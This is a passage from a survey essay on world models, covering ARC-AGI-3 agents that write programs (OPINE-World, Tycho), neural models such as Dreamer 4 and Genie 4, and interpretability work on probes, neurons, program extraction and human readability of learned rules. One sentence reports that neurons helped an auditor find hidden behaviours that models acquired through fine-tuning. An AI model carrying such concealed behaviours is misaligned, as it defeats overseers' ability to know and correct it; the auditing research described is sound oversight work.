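At the highest effort, the textual version finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baselines' total of 17,135, so the answer to the question in the study's title is "no" for this language model on these games. Verification still reduced the textual version's actions by about a quarter. Small changes to the setup can matter as much as any of these components. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 74.78 to 82.01 after the addition of a faster connection to the game and a prompt telling a stuck agent to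 look for what it had missed.

### OPINE-World and the choice of experiments

A replay test shows whether a model fits past observations, but doesn't help the agent choose what to try next. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) added a record of what the agent has and hasn't tried. The system keeps a Python program, English notes for ideas too vague to program, and a table of the effects each action has had on each type of object in each situation.

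Because the games are deterministic, mixed effects in the table mean that the model is missing a distinction. Suppose the player presses "right" ten times and moves six times. If the program learns to distinguish open squares from walls, the ten cases split into two consistent groups. OPINE-World gives each such group an uncertainty of

$$1 - \frac{s}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ is how many show the most common effect. The open squares get $1 - 6/7 = 0.14$ and the walls $1 - 4/5 = 0.20$. By the same formula, the ten cases taken together would get $1 - 6/11 = 0.45$. The agent sees which effects are still uncertain or untested and can aim its next actions at them.

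Courtis and colleagues report that OPINE-World raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 84.3%. The 78.4% is for the public games, but the 1.5% seems to come from different ones. Lehmann and colleagues list Opus 4.8's score as 1.52% on the foundation's unpublished semi-private games and 4.79% on the public games. On the public games, then, the score rose from about 5% to 78%. That is still a very large rise, but it combines the effects of the program, the notes, the table and all the other tools.

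Removing the table lowered the score of Opus 4.8 to 58.2% and the number of games it completed from 20 to 12. In the nine games where the number of completed levels differed, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the version without the table discovered 449. Both could model nearly all the effects they had seen (99.9% and 96.4%), so the version without the table failed mainly because it gathered too little evidence. After 400 actions per game, an agent that sometimes explored at random had scored 39%, compared with 53% for the version without the table and 66% for the full system.

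Courtis and colleagues also tested the programs on unrecorded moves. They ran several versions of the system five times each on the same 757 actions from one game, then compared the resulting programs with the real game on randomly generated play. The full system predicted 83.9% of the next states exactly, compared with 66.9% without the persistent notes and 71.6% without the table. Results varied widely between runs, and the test covered only one game.

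### Tycho and the option of having no model

Tycho does not require the agent to build a world model. Lehmann and colleagues gave every agent the same searchable record of past screens and actions, a workspace and Python, and compared four policies. In the first, the agent plays without a world model. In the second, it can choose to write one itself. In the third, it asks a separate "builder" agent for one, and in the fourth, a builder steps in automatically whenever a prediction fails.

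Their July 2026 experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, with one run per policy. "Predictions right" is the share of next screens that the model predicted correctly, among those it could be tested on. "Actions on a plan" is the share of actions that matched a plan from Tycho's planner.

| Policy | Score | Levels completed | Predictions right | Actions on a plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 79.07 | 157 | – | – | $6,110 |
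| Agent writes its own | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | 0.9% | $7,660 |
| Builder on request | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 0.2% | $6,510 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 5.9% | $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate models but scored lower than the other two policies that used models. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that accurately predicting transitions is not enough for good play. The scores are weak evidence for this, since automatic repair reached the limit on language-model calls in five of the seven games it failed to finish. The game sk48 is better evidence, because the builder on request wrote a simulator that matched the observed moves, but the agent still did not know the goal. It guessed several goals, planned for each one and spent 314 actions without completing a level.

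The builder on request beat the policy without a model by 9.4 points. Its models were usually wrong and the agent almost never followed the planner's plans, so simulating ahead with that planner can't explain much of the gain. The agent may have benefited from its own search code, which the table doesn't count, or from a second agent's analysis of the game.

In November 2026 the team repeated the comparison with four current language models and three runs per condition. The average score was at least 98.68 in all 16 conditions, and the agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. Only actions and cost still differ:

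| Actions and cost for all 25 games | No world model | Agent writes its own | Builder on request | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047, $26 | 6,623, $35 | 6,531, $91 | 6,516, $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014, $49 | 6,763, $62 | 6,449, $161 | 6,277, $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301, $142 | 8,092, $146 | 8,247, $134 | 7,050, $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306, $164 | 7,234, $158 | 7,177, $160 | 6,791, $449 |

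The GPT models built world models when they had the option. They used 4% to 6% fewer actions with either builder policy than with the policy without a model, compared game by game. The Claude models almost never built one unless the system did it for them, calling the builder only once in the twelve runs in which they could have. Automatic repair cut actions by 14% for Fable 5.2 and 6% for Opus 5.5, at about three times the cost.

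Based on the averages in the table, writing its own world model cost GPT-6.2 Sol about 2 cents per action saved, while automatic repair cost Opus 5.5 about 55 cents. These prices are hard to justify for a video game, but they would be low in settings where a wrong action is expensive.

### What raised the scores

The explicit model, the surrounding tools and memory, and the language model all changed between the first results on ARC-AGI-3 and the perfect scores of late 2026. Figures that Lehmann and colleagues collected make it possible to roughly separate the effects of these changes. The "standard harness" in the table is the foundation's minimal interface between a language model and a game.

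| What changed | Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness, semi-private games | 1.5% | 81.2% |
| Keeping the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations | GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Tycho's records, tools and workspace, without a world model | Claude Opus 4.8, public games | 4.8% | 79.1% |
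| A world model from a builder on request | Claude Opus 4.8 in Tycho, public games | 79.1% | 88.5% |

These gains can't be added up, because each depends on what was already in place, and the third row also includes a higher effort setting. Still, most of Opus 4.8's improvement came before anyone asked it for a world model. Memory alone can also produce high scores. Lehmann and colleagues report that PRO-LONG, which stores every move in a log that the agent can search, scored 94.7% with Claude Fable 5 without requiring a world model, although its agents sometimes wrote transition programs on their own.

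Large gains from a whole system are therefore poor evidence that explicit models help. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% in a system where it was instructed to write an executable model. The agents maintained such code in 22 of the 25 games, but they also had memory and other tools. The textual version in Rodionov's follow-up used the same language model and scored 92% to 96% without being required to maintain a program.

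The component tests support the narrower claim that writing a program usually helps a language model too weak to finish the games alone if the model must test the program against its records. Without such tests, the program often doesn't help. The strongest models' scores have no room left to improve, so the remaining benefit for them is finishing in fewer actions. More reasoning may have the same effect. In the foundation's test, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting finished the public games in 6,147 actions, fewer than in any of the 48 Tycho runs, without being asked to build a world model. No one has compared results at that setting with and without an explicit world model.

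### Public and unseen games

All four studies used only the 25 public games. The foundation describes these as an easier demonstration set and reserves the others for claims about generalization. Language models score higher on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.5 and later models also came out after the public games did, so their training data may include solutions. Hiding the benchmark's name, as Rodionov did, makes it harder for a model to recall a solution, but a model could still recognize a game from its screens. The developers also improved some of these systems while watching them play public games.

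The newest models probably didn't get their near-perfect scores by memorizing solutions, because they also do well on games that the foundation has never published. In the foundation's tests on the 55 semi-private games, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and GPT-6.2 Sol 97.4%, again without being required to use a world model. It is still unknown whether an explicit world model would save actions on those games, or help a weaker language model as much as it did on the public ones.

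### Whether anyone has read the programs

The studies mostly measured how well the agents played. None tested whether people could understand the programs, predict what they would do or find their mistakes. Rodionov asked the agent for simpler code but did not measure its readability. Courtis and colleagues came closer by measuring the programs' structure. In the game they studied most closely, the full system wrote about 1,000 lines divided into 61 functions. When they changed the direction in which the game's doors slide, the system corrected its program by editing about 5 lines on average, while programs that kept all the rules in one large function needed changes to 314. A language model made these repairs, so they show that a change can stay local, but not that a person could find where to make it.

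Lehmann and colleagues compared one program in detail with the source code of the game it models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the program, 1,319 lines of Python, for the game ls20, in which the player carries a pattern and has to rotate, recolour and reshape it to match a target. The program reproduced all 394 transitions in the replay test, and its rules for walls, rotation and colour were correct. It lists the 24 possible shape changes in a table, whereas the game steps through a cycle of six shapes, but the results are the same.

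The comparison also revealed faults that replay had missed. The program has no rule for losing a life, so it can never predict that the game is over. Replay missed this because every replayed attempt had ended in success. The program also has the wrong condition for when some moves are free. As with the Sokoban theories, the researchers had the true rules to compare the program with.

The agent's notes on the same game also record why it revised its hypotheses. It had encoded each pattern as a number and saw pattern 179 become 461 at a tile showing 282. Since 179 + 282 = 461, it proposed that the tile adds the two numbers, with totals wrapping around at 512, and predicted 231 for the next contact. The result was 413, so the agent dropped the rule. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the agent also wrote that two bitwise operations, OR and XOR, would explain the change from 179 to 461, but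 they actually give 443 and 425.

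## Neural world models: what they predict and how far they can be read

The programs written for ARC-AGI-3 predict a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells that changes when the player acts. Large neural world models predict first-person video of worlds with monsters, boats and crafting menus, at about 20 frames per second. They learn from recordings and don't need the objects to be defined beforehand.

### Predicting a compressed image

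A colour frame of 640 × 360 pixels contains 691,200 numbers, most of which have little bearing on what happens next. A latent world model therefore compresses each frame before it predicts anything:

$$z_t = \text{enc}(x_{\le t}) \qquad z_{t+1} \sim \text{dyn}(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) \qquad \hat{x}_t = \text{dec}(z_{\le t}) \qquad \hat{v}_t = \text{value}(z_{\le t})$$

The encoder turns the frames $x$ into latent states $z$, which are much shorter lists of numbers. The learned dynamics, $\text{dyn}$, are the transition function, which takes the states and actions so far and draws one of the possible next states at random. The model can therefore represent chance, unlike the Apperception Engine's language. The decoder turns a latent state back into a picture, and the value head estimates how much reward the agent will collect from that state on. An agent can train on rollouts of the dynamics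 without decoding any frames, so during that training the decoder is mainly useful to people who want to see what the model predicts.

A model like this might represent a lit lamp as (0.8, −0.3) and a dark one as (−0.7, 0.1). Pressing the switch changes the state from one pair to the other, but neither number in a pair means "on".

LeWorldModel has to force its vectors apart so that the encoder does not give every frame the same vector. Another solution is to train the encoder together with the decoder, which can't redraw the frames from their vectors if the vectors are all the same.

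### Dreamer 4

Dreamer is a line of agents that learn to act inside their own world models. According to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), the earlier versions combined a recurrent network with random latent variables, and DreamerV2 was the first agent with a learned model to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and applied the agent to Minecraft.

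Their model, Dreamer 4, has 2 billion parameters, 1.6 billion of them in the dynamics model. It learned from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, or about 183 million frames. PoE-World used at most 4,000 frames per Atari game, though it also had a program that picked out the objects. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, but the finished model runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

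The dynamics produce each new latent state by removing noise. During training, the network receives a mixture of random noise $z_0$ and the true next state $z_1$:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1$$

and has to recover $z_1$, given the past and the action. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and predicts the clean state four times. It moves a quarter of the way to its first prediction, then a third of the remaining distance to the next, then half, then all of it. Many video models predict the direction from noise to data instead. Hafner and colleagues found that this causes small errors that build up over a long video.

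Training has three phases. In the first, the model learns to predict video. In the second, the researchers add outputs for actions and rewards and train them on the same recordings. In the third, the agent trains by reinforcement learning on rollouts that the model generates, while the transformer's weights stay fixed.

Two details of this design affect how far the predictions can be trusted. The part of the network that predicts the future has no access to the agent's task, so the task can influence predictions only through the agent's actions. The researchers also trained the dynamics on an even sample of the recordings and excluded clips chosen for their successes from that training, since they would have made the predictions too optimistic. This neural model keeps prediction and objective separate within one network, which WorldCoder's optimistic programs don't do, even though they are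 readable.

### What the agent achieved

Dreamer 4 was tested on finding a diamond in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one. Dreamer 4 succeeded in seven of 1,000 one-hour episodes (0.7%), and no earlier agent had found any diamonds under these conditions. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

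People still supplied the plan, a fixed sequence of prompts that takes the agent from one intermediate task to the next. The value head could hardly have replaced it, because each step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.997. A reward one minute (1,200 steps) away therefore counts for less than 3% of its size.

In a more direct test of the world model, a human player received a starting frame and a task, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and the model generated everything that followed. Dreamer 4 supported 14 of the 16 tasks. The larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, supported 5, and a model called Lucid supported none.

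Dreamer 4 also needs few recordings with known actions. When it was trained on all the video but only 100 hours of mouse and keyboard data, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full action data brought on two measures of image similarity. When the action data covered only Minecraft's ordinary world, the model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two other dimensions, which have different blocks and scenery and appeared in its training only as video without actions. Symbolic learners such as WorldCoder and OneLife need data that includes the action at every step.

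### Where the predictions drift

Dreamer 4 bases its predictions on the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If a player builds a wall and turns away for longer than that, nothing in the model's input records the wall, so the model has to generate the view without that information when the player turns back. In a logic program with a frame axiom, the wall stays until some rule removes it, so the program doesn't have to keep regenerating it from memory as a video model does.

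Counting is another weakness. The model draws the inventory and crafting menus correctly, but the items in them are sometimes unclear or change over time. By contrast, OneLife's law for the stone pickaxe subtracts one wood and one stone, and the stock stays at the new number. Oasis drifts more dramatically, and soon after a player places a few blocks, it fills in large structures that nobody built.

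The usual measure of video quality can miss such faults. Hafner and colleagues generated 20-second videos, cut them into pieces of 16 frames, and compared the pieces statistically with real footage. The score (lower is better) fell from 306 for a basic design to 57 for the final one. But each piece lasts only 0.8 seconds, so a model in which walls vanish when they are out of view could still score well if every piece looks like Minecraft. The test with a human player is much better evidence, even with only 16 tasks.

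### Genie 4 and the worlds that symbolic learners have not reached

Dreamer 4 models one game, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models generate many kinds of world. *Genie 4* presents a model that turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore and change in real time. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan gained access on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

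Genie 4 adds sound and talking characters, and users can alter a scene by describing the change in words. A session lasts about two minutes, twice as long as before, according to *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (gen-ai.news, 2026). *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that longer sessions still show visible faults, and that Gemini language models work in the background to stop the simulation from contradicting itself. The system in *Code World Model* divides the work similarly, but uses a program instead of a neural network to keep the world consistent.

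Broader world models have offered somewhat less control. Hafner and colleagues could not run their Minecraft tasks on the previous version, Genie 3, because its only actions were camera movements and a general "interact" button. They also judged that such models, trained on varied real video and games, still had trouble with the exact physics of objects.

None of the symbolic learners described so far has learned a world like these from video. The nearest attempts all had help with perception or drawing:

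| Environment | Neural model | Nearest symbolic system |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, from first-person video | Dreamer 4 | OneLife, which learns a simpler survival game from structured text |
| A robot handling towels, bowls and balls | Dreamer 4, trained on robot videos | pix2pred, which predicts the result of a whole skill, using a vision-language model's predicates |
| Photorealistic worlds made from a prompt | Genie 4 | *Code World Model*, in which a neural video model draws the scene |

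In the robot case, people chose the actions of the simulated arm, which flipped a bowl and moved a towel. Objects like towels are hard to describe with a list of atoms because someone would first have to decide which of their countless shapes to name.

An overseer can also learn from a neural model without reading its weights. The decoder shows the predicted future as video, and the overseer can take the controls and try a different action, as one would force a sensor off in the two-sensor example. But each trial shows only one possible future, not why the model predicted it. The video also doesn't show anything out of view, such as the contents of a closed chest.

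### A board inside a network

Researchers began looking for readable states inside networks well before these video models appeared. The best-known case is Othello, a board game in which a player captures pieces by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves. The network learned to predict legal next moves from the names of squares, without being given a board or the rules.

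The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were right about nearly every square. Since a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, the researchers also changed the internal activity until the probe's prediction for a particular piece switched colour. The network's predictions then shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board, which was good evidence that the network used its record of the board.

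At first, only probes that were themselves small neural networks worked well. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a much simpler linear probe was enough if its labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network's categories differed from those of the people reading it, which is the same difficulty an auditor has with an invented predicate.

These experiments show the state but not how the network updates it after a move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. It found no sign of one compact rule for capturing pieces, though it could not rule one out. Such a set of separate rules can be accurate on ordinary games.

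*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York. The networks nearly always proposed a possible turn. But the street map reconstructed from those proposals contained streets that do not exist, and the networks performed badly when forced to take detours. A network can therefore have a state that people can read and that it uses, yet have a transition function that works only in situations the training data covered. A probe for the current street would not have revealed this problem. Trying moves absent from the recorded data did reveal it, and code models need a similar test.

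### What neurons reveal about transitions

The late-2026 work on neurons gives more reason to think that networks are legible. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that grow offshoots during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the end result because it no longer contains "iy". He also retrained an early image model with a better architecture but the same size and data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

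Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested it on one open language model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each piece of text raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron's role. Given only that description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, but the test used random text for comparison, which is easier than distinguishing between similar passages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that researchers usually train a second network to extract.

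Shone and Dunlap focused on what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it omits the name. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the neurons behind a recalled fact, even when there are many, mostly represent related concepts.

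Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that such neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that models had acquired from other researchers' fine-tuning.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neither objection contradicts the neuron counts, because researchers can catalogue nearly all of a network's parts and still have barely begun to explain how they work together.

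The number of parts is itself a problem, and it gets worse as models grow. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token, so a 40-layer network would use 12,800 neurons to predict one token, whereas the Sokoban theory has 12 rules in all. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

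Labeling every neuron in a world model correctly would still not show which part of the last frame made the door open in this one, because these neurons work on one position at a time. Attention, a different part of a transformer, moves information between positions. In Dreamer 4's dynamics model, information from earlier frames can reach the current one only through attention across time, which occurs in one layer out of four.

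Attention is harder to read. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, the units that carry out attention, and reports that a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what its behaviour on a narrow task suggests. One head seemed to select answers in multiple-choice questions, but it used the same selection mechanism much more widely. The neuron studies all concern language or still images, so it is not yet known whether the neurons of a video world model are equally legible. Investigating this would take fairly little effort.

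### Extracting a program

Instead of describing a network's parts, researchers can try to replace the whole network with a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for small recurrent networks, with a method called MIPS. Such a network updates a hidden state $h$ with each input $x$ and computes an output $y$ from it:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i) \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

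The function $f$ is a transition function, so MIPS extracts exactly what neuron labels leave out. It works in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and assigns bits or whole numbers to each cluster.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the resulting table of inputs and outputs, and writes them as Python.

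For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. The main lines of the program are:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, `a` is the digit of the answer, and `b` is the carry. The result of `^` is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the digits from the right. It first gets 1 and 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. It then gets 1 and 0, so with the carry it again writes 0 and carries 1. Finally, it writes the carried 1. The answer is 100, which is 4 in binary. This is the method children learn at school, and the network found it from examples.

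MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write the programs from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not. Of the four tasks that resemble a physical world model, MIPS solved three (an object moving freely, under gravity, and on a spring) and GPT-4 Turbo solved none. MIPS's 52% success rate is somewhat inflated, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly.

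The failures show how fragile the extraction is. MIPS handled addition in base 2 but not in bases 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Some networks were slightly noisy, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no neat formula fitted. Others stored information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters at all. There is also a problem of scale, since MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to strings of bits. With $b$ bits there are $(2^b)!$ ways:

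| Bits in the hidden state | Clusters | Possible assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about 21 trillion |

The method for whole numbers avoids this search but needs the states to lie on a regular lattice. The largest hidden state in the benchmark had 81 dimensions. Dreamer 4 represents each Minecraft frame with 256 tokens, each a list of numbers, and nothing suggests that these tokens form neat clusters. Michaud and colleagues named transformers as a next step. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) cites their work and addresses attention, which neuron labels omit.

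When a program can be extracted from a network, it can be proved correct as well as tested. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for checking programs mathematically, to show that their extracted binary adder is correct for numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, so the network may still fail on a long input that nobody tested. An auditor who has approved the program should therefore run it instead of the network.

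A correctly extracted program may still be hard to read. MIPS produced two programs for a network that adds up the last five numbers, and both give the right sums. The one produced without simplifying the weights contains the line `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With simplification, the corresponding line is `next_b = a`, which moves a stored number along by one place.

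## Can people check a learned program?

The two programs that MIPS extracted for adding up the last five numbers give the same answers, but one is far easier to follow, so writing a model in symbols doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts a test that Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed in 1988. Michie called a learner "weak" if its predictions improve with data, "strong" if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and "ultra-strong" if it passes on what it has learned in a form that people can use themselves. The Apperception Engine is strong, but Evans and colleagues did not test whether it is ultra-strong.

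### Experiments with readers

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They measured understanding by having people study a short program and then answer seven questions about it.

Their main experiment used an invented chemistry in which some pairs of substances react and others don't. The hidden concept had the same structure as "grandparent", since two substances react if a third one links them in the right way. An ILP system called Metagol learned four correct rules from a few examples. The participants were 43 students at the University of Osnabrück who knew Prolog, a logic programming language. Of the 22 who first had to find the rules themselves, 13 wrote something down and only one was right, and the table excludes that student.

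| Mean score out of 7 | Before seeing the rules | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Students who first looked for the rules themselves | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Students who received the rules at once | – | 4.33 |

This is a large gain, though the low starting score makes it look somewhat larger than it is. Five of the seven questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would earn about 2.5 points on those alone. Students probably scored less because they could answer "don't know". Cropper and colleagues cite the study beside their claim that people can easily read logic programs. The study supports a narrower claim, that students with training in logic could apply four correct rules to about 60% to 75% of the questions.

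An earlier experiment in the same paper tested what makes a program easy to read. Its 78 participants, also Osnabrück students, studied four programs about family relations, each defining an unnamed predicate `p`. The rules used the familiar words `mother` and `father` for some students and `q1` and `q2` for others. The researchers also asked what `p` meant.

| Meaning of `p` | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score | Mean score of those who named it wrongly |
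|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who knew what a program was about answered more questions correctly, although answering the questions may instead have helped them name it. Familiar words made the programs easier to understand. Length was a poor guide to difficulty. The ancestor program is short, but it refers to itself, and students did worst on it. Adding an invented predicate for "parent" made the great-grandparent program much shorter but helped only in the hardest condition, where the effect was of borderline significance ($p = 0.09$).

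Evans and colleagues cite this study when they concede that large programs can be hard to read, though they still consider them easier to read than a network's weights. The study can't confirm that comparison, because none of its participants had to read weights. Its results on naming are more relevant to the engine. One stray reading led the engine to invent three predicates that only counted time steps. A reader couldn't name these predicates after anything in the world, because they correspond to nothing in it.

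### When an explanation does harm

Reading a correct program can even make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. There are three islands with three territories each, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A logic-based learner had found a winning strategy, and the researchers turned its rules into short texts and highlighted boards. Everyone practised on example positions and was told which moves were right, but only half saw the explanations.

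The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, with middling scores before training. The explanations helped with positions that a player could win in two moves ($p = 0.028$). The simple rule for these positions is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose last square is free. For wins in three moves, people who had seen the explanations did worse than those who had practised without them ($p = 0.005$). The explanations made no difference for wins in one move.

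Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". To help, an explanation must be short enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than working out the answer directly. An explanation of an immediate win fails on effort, because people can simply see the winning move. The strategy for three moves fails on length, since it has seven clauses when written out in full. To measure length, the researchers count the programs that a learner would have to tell apart:

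$$B = m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clauses, $m$ the number of rule patterns, $p$ the number of predicates and $j$ the largest number of conditions in a clause. The Island Game has $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. Four clauses allow about a million programs and seven allow about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for people recruited online and four for students, based on what participants could write about their own strategies.

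These limits are only rough. The researchers derived them from the same experiment they used to confirm the theory, which had only three kinds of position to explain. The student comparison included only nine people, two of whom had no explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. Still, a limit near four clauses would be far below the 43 clauses of the Lava Crossing model. Ai and colleagues also recount that chess experts had trouble understanding the decision trees that early programs learned for endgames, because the trees were so complex.

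The order and form of the rules may raise the limit. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) showed that people understand some pairs of tasks better when they learn them in a particular order, and that explaining the earlier task can help with the later one. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) found that people described a classifier three times as accurately when each of its rules stood alone as when the rules formed a chain of "else if" conditions. This favours the separate rules of a logic program over a long Python function.

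An auditor can keep a program on the screen, take notes and run it, which is easier than keeping the strategy in their head, as the Island Game players had to. But an auditor also has to find mistakes, which is harder than what participants did in the 2018 and 2020 experiments. They only had to apply rules that were already correct, so the results are little evidence of how many mistakes a reader would miss.

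### Four rules without their names

Familiar names may make a program seem better understood than it is. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that symbolic models seem interpretable mostly because of the names attached to their parts. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects rain and a sprinkler, which make a pavement wet and slippery. Replacing every label with a random string leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the diagram no longer looks interpretable. Wentworth defines interpretability as the match between a model's internal parts and things in the world, and he argues that people can check this match no better for a node labelled "tree" than for a neuron that seems to detect trees.

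The argument is easy to try on a lamp whose switch changes position with every press:

```
press(S) and down(S)         =>   up(S)
press(S) and up(S)           =>   down(S)
up(S) and controls(S, L)     ->   on(L)
down(S) and controls(S, L)   ->   off(L)

exactly one of:  up(S), down(S)
exactly one of:  on(L), off(L)
```

With neutral names, the same program reads:

```
p1(X) and p3(X)     =>   p2(X)
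p1(X) and p2(X)     =>   p3(X)
p2(X) and r(X, Y)   ->   p4(Y)
p3(X) and r(X, Y)   ->   p5(Y)

exactly one of:  p2(X), p3(X)
exactly one of:  p4(Y), p5(Y)
```

It makes the same predictions, but it could now just as well describe a valve that starts and stops the flow in a pipe. Even someone who knows that it is about switches and lamps can't tell which of `p4` and `p5` means "lit", because exchanging `p2` with `p3` and `p4` with `p5` throughout gives the same four rules. So an overseer who reads that a plan ends in `p4(lamp)` doesn't know whether the lamp will be on. Symmetries like this one also allow reasoning shortcuts.

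Even after the renaming, a reader can still see that `p1` moves X back and forth between two states and that Y follows X. The reader can also find a fault without knowing what the symbols mean. Suppose two different X's are linked to the same Y, one in state `p2` and the other in `p3`. The rules then make Y both `p4` and `p5`, which the last constraint forbids. In plain words, the program fails for a lamp with two switches, such as the light on many staircases.

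Wentworth is therefore right about concept grounding, but his title claims more than that. A program also shows how its predictions follow from one another, and the 2018 experiments suggest that people can use this structure without familiar names, though less easily. His argument also applies more to the predicates a program invents than to those it is given. In the Apperception Engine, the user attaches given predicates such as `on` to particular sensor readings, so readers have to imagine a link to the data only for the invented ones.

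A review of the post accepts its main point but calls the title too strong, because a model's size also affects how interpretable it is. A model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but if the two need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The reviewer expects a symbolic system with human-level general intelligence to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections.

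One commenter disagreed that size must have this effect, citing the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. All three are symbolic models of some part of the world, and the commenter considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models, even if no single person understands all of one. Wentworth argued in the same discussion that large human-written programs also have this problem, that their variables drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this.

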